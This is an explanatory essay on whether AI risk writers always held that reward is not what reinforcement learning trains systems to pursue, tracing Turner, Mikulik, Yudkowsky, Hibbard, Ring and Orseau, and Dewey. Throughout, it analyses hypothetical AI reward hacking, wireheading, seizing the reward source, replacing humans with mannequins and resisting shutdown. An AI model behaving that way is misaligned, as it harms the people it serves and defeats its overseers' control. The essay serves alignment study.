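# Did AI risk writers always hold that reward is not the optimization target?

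## What the claim says, and what it would mean to have always held it

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Textbooks commonly describe the result as an agent that maximizes reward. According to one well-known argument for AI catastrophe, such an agent, if capable enough, would take control of whatever produces its reward and stop any human who might interfere.

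In July 2022 Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, published an essay on this question. *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that training on reward will probably not produce a system whose main aim is reward. Some of the people who warn of AI catastrophe replied that few of them had ever believed otherwise. Turner and other critics hold that leading texts had said such training would produce such a system, and that nobody admitted the change. They cite writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "reward is the target" and "we always said this" each have several meanings.

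### How reinforcement learning works

A trained system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each available action. A separate program, the training algorithm, runs the policy, records its actions and the rewards that followed, and then changes the network's internal numbers, called parameters. When training ends, the algorithm stops and the policy continues to act without it.

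A simple algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. More elaborate methods such as PPO, a common choice for training language models, descend from it. After each action REINFORCE changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here a is the action the policy took, and π(a) is the probability the policy had given it. The last factor, ∇ log π(a), is the direction to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward so far. Their difference, R − b, is a simple form of the advantage, which measures how much better than usual the action turned out. The step size α is a small constant. The update makes the action more likely if it turned out better than usual and less likely if it turned out worse, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

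Reward appears in this formula once, as a multiplier on a step. Vladimir Mikulik pointed out in his essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that the policy makes each decision without access to the reward, which the algorithm uses only between actions. In Turner's metaphor, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

REINFORCE is a model-free method, which adjusts action tendencies from reward alone. A model-based method learns a model of the world that predicts where each action leads, and often what reward follows, then plans by comparing predicted futures. Many systems combine the two. The difference matters because a note added to Turner's essay in September 2023 limits it to model-free methods of the REINFORCE and PPO type.

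The extreme case of model-based learning is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward under that weighted mixture. No computer can do this calculation. AIXI pursues reward by definition, so there is no question of what goal training has instilled in it. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and collect reward forever, except in special cases such as a reward that never varies, but he denies that any real system trained by reinforcement learning has AIXI as its limit.

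The behavior he grants to AIXI is wireheading, which means obtaining reward by taking over the signal or its source instead of doing the task. It is easy to confuse with specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about reward-seeking, illustrated the difference with a powerful health assistant trained on a reward computed from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A wireheading assistant would set its own reward signal to infinity and fortify the hardware, while a specification-gaming one would leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise on pain of death. Both cases end in disaster, so an author who predicts disaster from a badly chosen reward has not necessarily predicted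 wireheading.

### A robot and a reward button

Suppose a robot has two actions. Putting trash away earns a reward of 1, and pressing a button that delivers reward directly earns 10. The robot's policy has one adjustable number per action, called a logit. The softmax rule turns the two logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of both. At the start, the robot presses the button with probability p = one in a million.

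The expected reward, J, is 10p + 1(1 − p), or about 1.000009. For a softmax policy, the expected gradient on an action's logit is that action's probability times the amount by which its reward r exceeds J:

p(r − J) ≈ 0.000001 × (10 − 1) = 9 × 10⁻⁶

With a step size of 0.1, the average update raises the button's logit by less than a millionth. Pressing the button earns ten times the reward for the task, but learning barely moves towards it, because the average update is multiplied by the tiny probability of pressing it.

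The updates are also much less even than the average suggests. In the one episode in a million when the robot presses the button, the advantage is about 9, the button's logit rises by 0.9, the trash logit falls by as much, and the chance of pressing rises about sixfold. In every other episode the logits barely change. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that the robot presses at least once is about 1 percent. If it never presses, every reward is 1, so the baseline is 1, the advantage is 0, and neither logit changes.

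A planner that knows the rewards for the same two actions and picks the better-rewarded one presses the button on its first move. It has the same reward function as the REINFORCE robot, but it uses reward to choose its action, whereas reward only affects the robot's updates, and only for actions the robot has tried.

The example is simple partly because it leaves out long training. The gradient grows as p grows, and if the algorithm could follow the exact average gradient, a robot with a step size of 0.1 would reach even odds of pressing after about 560,000 updates and would soon do little else. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that exact updates of this kind reach the best action. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 5/(t·c²), where c is the lowest probability the best action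 has had during training. If c is one in a million, this worst-case bound is too loose to be useful until trillions of updates have passed. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the version which learns from sampled actions also converges on the best action, at any constant step size. Model-free learning will therefore find the button if the robot can go on trying forever without penalty. Turner's answer is that real systems do not explore like that.

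The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the robot had started out pressing the button one time in ten, the expected gradient on the button would have been 0.81, or 90,000 times as large, and training would have quickly locked in the habit. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer", meaning that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. A language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so one in a million may be a poor guess for its starting probability. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyze that case.

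The robot example also leaves out generalization. The robot faces a single situation with two logits, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training in one changes its behavior in others. Mikulik illustrates this with an agent that learns to reach the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. In new mazes, the doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. Given the same training record, the agent might still find the exit, act incompetently, or competently go to the red objects.

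Generalization can also favor reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about how to get reward or relies on a skill local to that task. Either route can in principle reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment carries over in part to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives better results on average at the start, and carries over at least as well as the local skills do, then adding more varied environments shifts the outcome towards reward-seeking, even if it starts out less likely. The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic and tests none of them on a real training run, so it shows only that this outcome is possible. An objector in the 2024 forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* rejects the claim even when it is restricted to model-free training,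 because such training can produce a policy that contains its own learning algorithm, which may pursue reward.

### Three senses of "optimize"

Much of the confusion in the older texts comes from the verb "optimize". A system is optimized for X if some process selected or adjusted it for scoring well on X. It is optimizing for X if it chooses its actions to bring about X. It is optimal for X if no alternative would score higher.

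Mikulik uses two examples to distinguish "optimized" from "optimizing". Evolution optimized humans for replication, yet few people care about replication as such. If they did, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular. A bottle cap is heavily optimized for its purpose but isn't optimizing for anything.

The word "optimal" needs the same care. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they find matching wording in the standard reinforcement learning textbook. They argue that the belief is false in practice. A trained model falls short of the optimum because its network cannot represent every function, its training data are a finite sample of the world, and the algorithm stops before finding the best parameters. None of these errors can be negative,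 so they cannot cancel out, and any one of them breaks the assumption.

That argument doesn't settle what a system is trying to achieve. A beginner at chess optimizes for winning but plays far from optimally, while a table that lists the best action for every training situation could be optimal in training without pursuing anything. The trash robot after 10,000 episodes is, most likely, optimized for reward, far from optimal for it, and not optimizing for it in any useful sense, since its mind is just two numbers. A sentence such as "reinforcement learning agents maximize reward" is compatible with all three senses, so a reader has to work out from context which one the author meant.

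### The weak claim, the strong claim and a third point

The weak claim is that training on a reward does not guarantee a system that pursues that reward. The strong claim is that training on a reward will probably not produce a system whose main goal is that reward. The strong claim implies the weak one but goes much further. A writer could consistently accept the weak claim while expecting nine in ten powerful systems to be reward seekers, or only one in ten.

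The two claims also require different evidence. A single counterexample, such as the robot that never tries its button, proves the weak claim. The strong claim is a forecast about realistic training, where long runs, starting tendencies and generalization all matter, so no two-action example can prove or refute it.

Turner argues for the strong claim and defines pursuing reward in terms of choices. A "reward optimizer", in his usage, reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A system can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

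Earlier writing is also ambiguous about what "reward" means. Mikulik wrote in 2019 that it is "not trivially true" that a system optimized for high reward is optimizing for reward, which is nearly the wording of the weak claim. He added that by default he expected the two to differ. That sounds like the strong claim, but he was contrasting the objective that the reward stands for, reaching doors, with some other objective, such as reaching red things. (The 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, which he co-wrote, calls these the base objective and the mesa-objective.) Mikulik would say that an agent that truly wanted to reach doors had learned the right goal. By Turner's definition, that agent is not a reward optimizer, because it would walk to the door even if it got no reward for doing so. When an author writes that an AI "may not pursue its reward", "reward" may mean the signal or the thing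 that the signal measures, and only the first meaning bears on wireheading.

Turner also makes a claim about reward functions themselves, as distinct from trained systems. He thinks a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, a set of numbers that determines how strongly each event will reshape the policy, and does not express a goal. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states the opposite view, the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Turner's view fits better with the common engineering practice of reward shaping. To speed up learning, designers often give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as rolling towards the trash, although nobody values the rolling. Turner cites this practice as the most prominent exception to the habit of reading rewards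 as preferences.

The tension also arises outside AI. In slides from 2026 on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on the concept. Reward must supply simple signals for updating behavior, and it must also be something the agent tries to achieve. Turner in effect keeps the first demand and drops the second.

Someone can accept this thesis and still expect training to produce reward seekers, since it might happen to reinforce the pursuit of reward. Someone can also hold the strong claim and still call the reward function an "objective", the usual term in the field. Showing that AI risk writers held the weak claim early on therefore doesn't show that Turner's essay contained nothing new.

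### What "we always said this" could mean

The reply to Turner could mean at least four things. Each requires different evidence, and some are much easier to defend than others.

| What the reply asserts | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some proponents said it before 2022 | One dated passage that makes the claim about trained systems | None directly; a thorough search that finds nothing would count heavily against it |
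| The most-read texts said it | The claim in plain words in the books and essays that newcomers read | Silence in those texts, or the claim only in a footnote or a specialist paper |
| Those texts never said the opposite | Every passage on reward-seeking either concerns AIXI and similar planners or describes a mere possibility | One unhedged statement that systems trained by reinforcement learning will pursue their reward |
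| The case for risk never depended on the opposite | The argument still reaches its conclusion after the reader strikes out reward-seeking | An argument in which reward-seeking is the only route to catastrophe |

Each row needs to be checked against both the weak claim and the strong one. The top row is already settled for the weak claim, because Mikulik's essay predates Turner's by almost three years. But this shows only that the idea was available to readers of a specialist forum in 2019, not what Yudkowsky or Bostrom had told a much larger audience. A passage that makes the claim also doesn't cancel one that contradicts it, since the same author can write both.

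The type of system matters most in the row about saying the opposite. Turner himself agrees that AIXI would seize its reward button, so a statement to that effect is not evidence against its author unless the author goes on to apply the conclusion to systems that people train. Confidence also matters, because "could wirehead" is consistent with the strong claim and "will wirehead" is not. Recollections of what people used to say in conversation may well be accurate, and they are relevant to what those people believed, but they cannot show what the texts contained.

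To show that an author's position changed, we need two passages about the same kind of system: an earlier one in which the author asserts that it will pursue reward, and a later one in which the author denies this or says only that it might. The change is a refinement if the original text already offers another way to reach its conclusion without that premise. Otherwise it is a concession, even if someone later makes a new argument for the same conclusion.

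Acknowledgment is a separate matter that requires the author to identify the earlier claim and say that it was wrong or too broad, in a place where people who relied on it could find out. Quietly dropping the claim does not count, and neither does a correction by a colleague. For example, Mikulik cannot acknowledge an error on Yudkowsky's behalf.

Turner's own essay shows how the test works on a small scale. In November 2022 Turner added a note saying that the original description of how reward reinforces computations "is not true in general" and explaining the new wording. The correction leaves the essay's main argument intact, so it is an acknowledged refinement. A note from September 2023 is harder to classify. It restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, but the body still gives Turner's opinion that "the key lessons apply to the general case". The note could be a clarification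 of what Turner had meant all along or a retreat from a broader claim.

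## Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2011: evolution, and an AI trained on smiles

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. Over the next ten years he developed two ideas that bear on the dispute with Turner. The first is that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who do not aim at it, which resembles the weak claim. The second is a prediction that sounds like an AI pursuing its reward: an AI reinforced for human happiness, as shown in faces and voices, would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

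### Evolution's products do not pursue fitness

Yudkowsky (2001) already warned readers in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* not to confuse evolution's behavior with human thought. Loyalty to friends probably helped our ancestors reproduce, but the evolutionary motives "are nowhere represented in our cognition", and people can be honest friends.

Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known form in November 2007, in the blog essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and taste buds steered people towards them. In rich countries today calories are plentiful enough to do harm, and bread lacks the micronutrients of leaves and nuts, but our taste buds don't respond to either problem. *Adaptation Executors*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, says that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories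 and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same month as his first essay, adds that selection for fitness alone left humans with many separate desires instead of one desire for fitness.

The point about evolution becomes the weak claim if we replace selection with training and fitness with reward. One case of creatures coming to want something other than what selection favored is enough to prove the weak claim. But it doesn't show how often this happens, so it lends little support to the strong claim.

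The 2007 essays discuss organisms, and Yudkowsky left readers to decide whether the argument applied to machine learning. In 2001 he had reached a different conclusion about evolved machines. He considered a case in which programmers copy an AI many times, mutate the copies blindly and keep the ones that play the best chess. He argued that such an AI would evolve an instinct for preserving pawns but none for preserving its own memory, whereas many people assumed that the survivors would want to live and reproduce. He reasoned that because winning is the only way to reproduce, a separate desire to reproduce would not improve the AI's play, and any set of goals would collapse into the simplest one, "Win at chess."

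The point about reproduction is the same as the taste-bud argument from six years later. But the programmers in the example score the AI on chess, and Yudkowsky expected it to want chess. If the chess score is the reward, he was predicting that selection would instill the goal the score stands for. He was much less sure what would happen if the same process were run with enough brute force to evolve a superintelligence. He wrote that the resulting mind would probably not be Friendly, and "I don't know what it would be." He did not argue in either year that a trained machine might fail to pursue its reward because humans fail to pursue fitness. That use of the analogy is prominent in his 2022 "List of Lethalities".

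### Pleasure, pain and the "wirehead fallacy"

*Creating Friendly AI* also discusses reward directly, as a question of how to design a mind. Yudkowsky often heard the objection that any superintelligence will maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain because nothing else is rational. He replied that pain and pleasure evolved to give feedback to animals that cannot reason about their mistakes. In his example, an AI that trips on a banana peel while crossing a room can work out which of its habits distracted it and weaken them, because its goal is to cross rooms.

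For simpler systems he thought that probability theory would do most of the work. His example is an AI that wants a loud noise, which it values at 100. It has watched a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone, and it is 80 percent confident that flashes of light cause noise. If they do, a flash brings noise 95 percent of the time. Flashing its own monitor costs 1 and has an expected payoff of

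0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

so it flashes the monitor, and hears nothing. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, silence was due in 24: the 20 where the hypothesis is false and 4 where it is true but the noise fails to come. Confidence therefore drops to 4/24, or about 17 percent. A second silence brings it down to about 1 percent, the expected payoff no longer covers the cost, and the AI gives up.

REINFORCE would also have made the useless action less likely, because the action earned a low reward. Yudkowsky's AI becomes less likely to take the action by revising a belief, and it has no reward signal to seize. When he wrote about "reinforcement" in 2001, he had this kind of belief revision in mind for his own design.

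Yudkowsky called a stronger form of the objection the "wirehead fallacy". It holds that "any indicator of success is the de facto supergoal" of a system. (A supergoal is a goal the system pursues for its own sake.) According to the objectors, a mind with a counter recording how many goals it has achieved would decide that its real goal was to raise the counter, and would consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. Yudkowsky replied that a mind can notice success through an ordinary thought, with no separate pleasure mechanism. He also argued that if indicators always displaced the things they indicate, the mind should go on to replace the counter with its own belief about the counter, and so on with no obvious stopping point.

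His most important answer is that a planner judges possible futures by the goals it has now. An AI that foresaw itself full of pleasure because its goal system had broken down would react with "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!" This answer works only for an AI that already has goals about the outside world. If training had given the AI no goal except the counter, it would favor wireheading when it judged futures the same way.

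Yudkowsky denied that wireheading was inevitable, but he listed it as a possible malfunction. He gave a real example from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Eurisko invented and rated its own rules of thumb, and one rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. The rule had no desires and was not trying to get a high rating, but Eurisko's rating system favored it and so optimized it for one.

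In 2001 Yudkowsky publicly rejected the idea that a mind must come to value its own measure of success. That is close to the weak claim, but he was defending an AI whose programmers would give it its goals, not one whose goals came out of training on a reward. He later withdrew most of the plan, writing in June 2006 that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, although some of its criticisms of other methods held up. He didn't mention the passages on wireheading in this retraction.

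### Hibbard's design and the mannequins of 2003

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had published a rival proposal in 2001. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines as "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforced those machines positively and unhappiness negatively. These machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values.

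This design contains two learners, a recognizer trained on examples and an agent that the recognizer rewards. Yudkowsky predicted that the combined system would lead to disaster, and there are two ways to read his prediction. In the signal reading, the agent tries to get as much reward as possible, and fake smiles are an easy way to do so. In the concept reading, training on examples produces a wrong idea of happiness that covers fake smiles as well as real ones, and the AI pursues that idea.

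The quarrel began in May 2003 with Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which argued mainly for government regulation. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) Yudkowsky (2003) replied on two mailing lists the next day, and his reply fits the concept reading. He worried less about people giving an AI selfish values than about people failing to give it the values they intended, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

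Later that month, Yudkowsky made the earliest version of the prediction in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered on 30 May. He wrote that a standard of happiness based on faces, voices and body language "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. He called Hibbard's reinforcement architecture "invariably fatal". He assumed, without hedging, that the AI would pursue whatever satisfied its built-in standard and would plan against humans to get it. It is unclear from the message whether he thought the fault lay in the standard or in the AI's pursuit of reward.

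Hibbard did not dispute that assumption. On 26 May, Hibbard (2003) had written that nobody can trace an AI's detailed thoughts, but that in general it "will try to satisfy its reinforcement values". He disagreed about what those values would become. On 11 May, Hibbard (2003) had written that a baby loves its mother because of simple values about warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and that as the child learns, these become connected to a rich set of values about her. He thought a truly intelligent AI would elaborate its simple values in the same way. In the 30 May message, he added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

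Hibbard's examples resemble what Turner and Quintin Pope later called shard theory, the view that reinforcement builds many values tied to particular contexts rather than a single goal of reward. In the baby example, simple reinforcement grows into care for a person. Hibbard used this example to defend reinforcement learning against Yudkowsky.

### Smiley faces, 2006

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for a book published in 2008. The draft used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky asked whether a network would put a miniature smiley face into "the same attractor" as a smiling person. He also asked whether an AI "hard-wired" to such code would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. An attractor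 here is effectively a category, so this wording favors the concept reading. "Hard-wired" adds that the AI will act on the category.

Hibbard (2006) objected on 5 June that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any person and would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. He also complained that Yudkowsky had tied Hibbard's idea to somebody else's failed neural network and had ignored a 2004 revision. In the revised design, one set of learning processes keeps relearning how to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by human agreement. Another set learns behavior, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first set measures. In his public reply, Hibbard called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

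The failed network comes from a story often told about machine learning. The US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the weather differed between the two sets of pictures. In his answer of 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) said that a network the size of a galaxy would have done the same. He then described how Hibbard's AI would go wrong. While young, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so it never gets the reinforcement that would teach it that they don't count. Once it is a superintelligence, correction no longer works, because its makers' "frantic frowns are outweighed" by an enormous number of molecular smiley faces.

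That sentence is the best evidence in the exchange for the signal reading. Frowns and smiley faces can outweigh each other only if both count towards a single total, and an AI that keeps making faces after the frowns begin acts as though the total is what matters. But the first half of the explanation is about gaps in the training examples, which supports the concept reading. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would have liked to use AIXI, which pursues reward by definition, as a mathematically clear example of "a similar" problem.

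Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and on 12 June Yudkowsky (2006) gave his fullest explanation. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles, since it could distinguish any two images that differ by a single pixel. He was concerned with whether it would "classify" them as its makers hope. The pictures contain all the information needed to tell them apart, but nothing in a picture marks it as a good example. Someone who wanted to detect cloudy days could have used the same photographs and labels as someone who wanted to detect tanks, and would have been dismayed when the network learned to find tanks.

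He illustrated this with two sets of data. The training set has three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". The second set has eighteen new things that the AI encounters after it becomes a superintelligence, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. One rule marks only the two human smiles "plus", and another also marks the three smiley faces "plus". Both rules fit all fifteen training examples, so no one can tell from the training set which one the AI has learned, and more computing power wouldn't help.

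This is a strong argument about the recognizer, and it is about machine learning, not biology. It shows that training a system on human judgments doesn't guarantee that it will judge as those humans would in new situations. Mikulik's example of a maze agent that might have learned to seek red things instead of doors illustrates a similar problem. But Yudkowsky didn't separate the recognizer from the agent. In his example, "the AI" that sorts the pictures is also the AI that grows up and acts, and he gave no separate argument that an agent rewarded by a faulty recognizer will adopt the recognizer's standard as its goal.

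In his final reply, on 15 June, Hibbard (2006) accepted "classify in the same way humans do" as better wording than his own. He then argued that humans largely agree on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to agree with them "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". This assumes that a learner reinforced for agreement will aim at agreement in every new situation, and Yudkowsky had just used two rules to show why it might not.

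### How Yudkowsky retold the prediction

Yudkowsky returned to the quarrel in August 2008 with the blog essay *Magical Categories*. The chapter had posed the outcome as a question, but in the essay he recalled having mentioned that Hibbard's AI "ends up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces". The title suggests the concept reading, since a magical category is a word such as "happiness" that seems simple to the speaker but depends on many hidden preferences, which a few examples cannot convey.

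In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) he described the same proposal as superintelligences with a utility function of "smiles". A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them, so an agent with this one wants smiles by definition. This description omits the step from reinforcement to goal, which Turner disputes. *Happiness maximizer*, an undated page by Yudkowsky and others, includes that step. It describes the proposal as having AIs take recognized pictures of smiling faces "as reinforcers, so that the grown version of the AI would value happiness". Here the designer uses the reinforcers in training and hopes that the AI will come to value happiness as a result.

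Together, these texts favor the concept reading of Yudkowsky's argument. The example of the faces also supports it, because an AI that wanted only a high number could write the number into its own memory, like the mind with the counter in 2001, and would never need to make a face. Yudkowsky never described a case that would completely separate the readings, such as an engineer cutting the wire between the recognizer and the agent. An AI that wanted reward would then lose interest in faces, except perhaps as a step towards repairing the wire, while an AI that wanted faces would keep making them.

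Yudkowsky still seems to have predicted reward-seeking. Turner defines a reward optimizer only by what the system chooses. The task in Hibbard's proposal was to make humans happy, so an AI that replaces happy people with mannequins that earn it reward has chosen to get reward without doing the task, even if it thinks of the mannequins as happiness. Judged by its behavior, the AI that Yudkowsky called "invariably fatal" looks like a reward optimizer, and he confidently expected it.

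This prediction does not contradict the strong claim in its restricted form. Turner's 2023 note restricts his essay to model-free methods, whereas Hibbard's machine predicts future happiness and uses the predictions as its values, which makes it a planner with the recognizer's standard built in. It is much closer to the planner that presses the reward button on its first move than to the REINFORCE robot that hardly ever finds the button. Yudkowsky, however, did not limit his own criticism to one type of system. He told Hibbard that the problem was "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", and that his target was the use of reinforcement learning "to do pretty much anything". He also thought that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, so he had little reason to ask what goals a powerful system built that way would have.

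Hibbard eventually acknowledged that his earlier idea was an error. In a September 2012 note on his website, Hibbard (2012), *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that his AI "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that they become easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to work by Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, but still rejected the claim about smiley faces, which he now called moot. He had also moved to the signal reading, since he now described an AI that reshapes people for the sake of its own reinforcement.

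The evolution argument could have changed this quarrel. In his message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard had described evolution as an example of reinforcement learning, in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations. Yudkowsky had held since 2001 that human minds do not contain evolution's motives. The weak claim about reinforcement learning itself follows from these two premises, but neither man put them together in the exchange, which took place thirteen years before Mikulik's essay. Yudkowsky had ended his last message by saying he needed to move on.

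## AIXI and the reward button, 2011 to 2016

During the 2006 dispute over smiley faces, Yudkowsky said he would have liked to use AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximizing agent, as a mathematically clear example. In 2011, other researchers presented two papers at a conference on artificial general intelligence, arguing mathematically that an agent defined to maximize reward will take control of the reward signal. Writers at the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, cited both papers. The conclusion is correct for agents that fit the definition, but it is less clear whether these writers also meant it to cover systems that people train.

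### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave several AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The world returns an observation, the program alters it, and the agent receives the altered version. For the reinforcement learning agent, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. By definition, this agent takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of future steps.

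Suppose the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step from honest work if it does. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

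P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 percent sure. Unless honest work already earns the maximum, a sufficiently confident agent will always use the box.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent reaches that level, because it has already explored its surroundings. The trash robot lacked that advantage, because it almost never tried its button. The agent with the delusion box only needs to predict correctly what the box would do, and doesn't need to be reinforced for using it.

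Giving the agent a goal in place of a reward doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a certain pattern, so it programs the box to show that pattern. Success loses half its value with each step of delay. If faking the pattern takes three steps and honest work takes ten, the agent will cheat once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1 percent. A third agent, which tries to predict its inputs, uses the box to make them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it would learn little from inputs it had written itself. The problem comes from defining success by what reaches the agent's sensors, and reward is one example.

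Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets its own reward to zero. Because the box supplies a reward of 1, only a change of code could lower the total, so the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. A wireheading agent therefore has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off. Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than full theorems, and inferred that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way.

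### From a definition to a method of training

The second conference paper, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), was about superintelligence. Dewey argued that maximizing expected reward is not a human goal, so advanced AI based on reinforcement learning "will often work at cross-purposes to us". He proposed "value learners" instead. The designers of a value learner tell it what counts as evidence about the right utility function, rather than the function itself, and it tries to learn that function and maximize it.

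The argument about reward is valid because it assumes that the agent's aim is fixed. These agents learn about the world, but nothing they experience can change their aim.

Dewey goes further in his abstract, writing that in the real world reinforcement learning can only "define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". This is nearly true by definition if "reinforcement learning" means a rule for choosing actions. If it means a way of training a policy, Dewey's statement contradicts even the weak claim, and the trash robot is a counterexample.

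An earlier draft may have been narrower. In a newsgroup discussion that Tyler (2011) started in April, Curt Welch complained that the draft never mentioned reinforcement learning. He agreed with its appendix that "reward maximizers" behave badly, but he thought Dewey's alternative was a reward maximizer too. Dewey answered that what its rewarder will do later matters to a reward maximizer, whereas a utility maximizer judges possible futures by its current utility function and so has little reason to change that function. Yudkowsky had given much the same answer to the "wirehead fallacy" in 2001. But Dewey and Welch's comparison of the two designs doesn't settle which one a training process would produce.

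A later LessWrong summary, *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, restricts Dewey's result to "AIXI-like agents". For example, such an agent would try to replace its human users with a more reliable mechanism if it depended on them for reward. Ring and Orseau studied uncomputable agents because such agents show the theoretical limits of computable ones. They applied the survival result more broadly, to "optimal real-world reinforcement-learning agents", a step Turner rejects.

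### "Today's reinforcement learning agents"

The plainest statement about existing systems is in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), published while Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute. The footnote refers to "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". It adds that such an agent may "wirehead" its own reward function, and cites both 2011 papers.

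Muehlhauser and Helm use "may" for wireheading, but they describe the goal without a hedge. Textbooks use similar words to mean only that training selects for high reward. Muehlhauser and Helm evidently meant more, because they treated wireheading as something an agent with this goal might do. In another note, they describe the 2011 papers as arguing that reinforcement learners cannot have goals about states of affairs in the world. On that view, Mikulik's agent that truly wants to reach doors could not exist. The view is about real trained programs, and it contradicts both the weak claim and the strong one.

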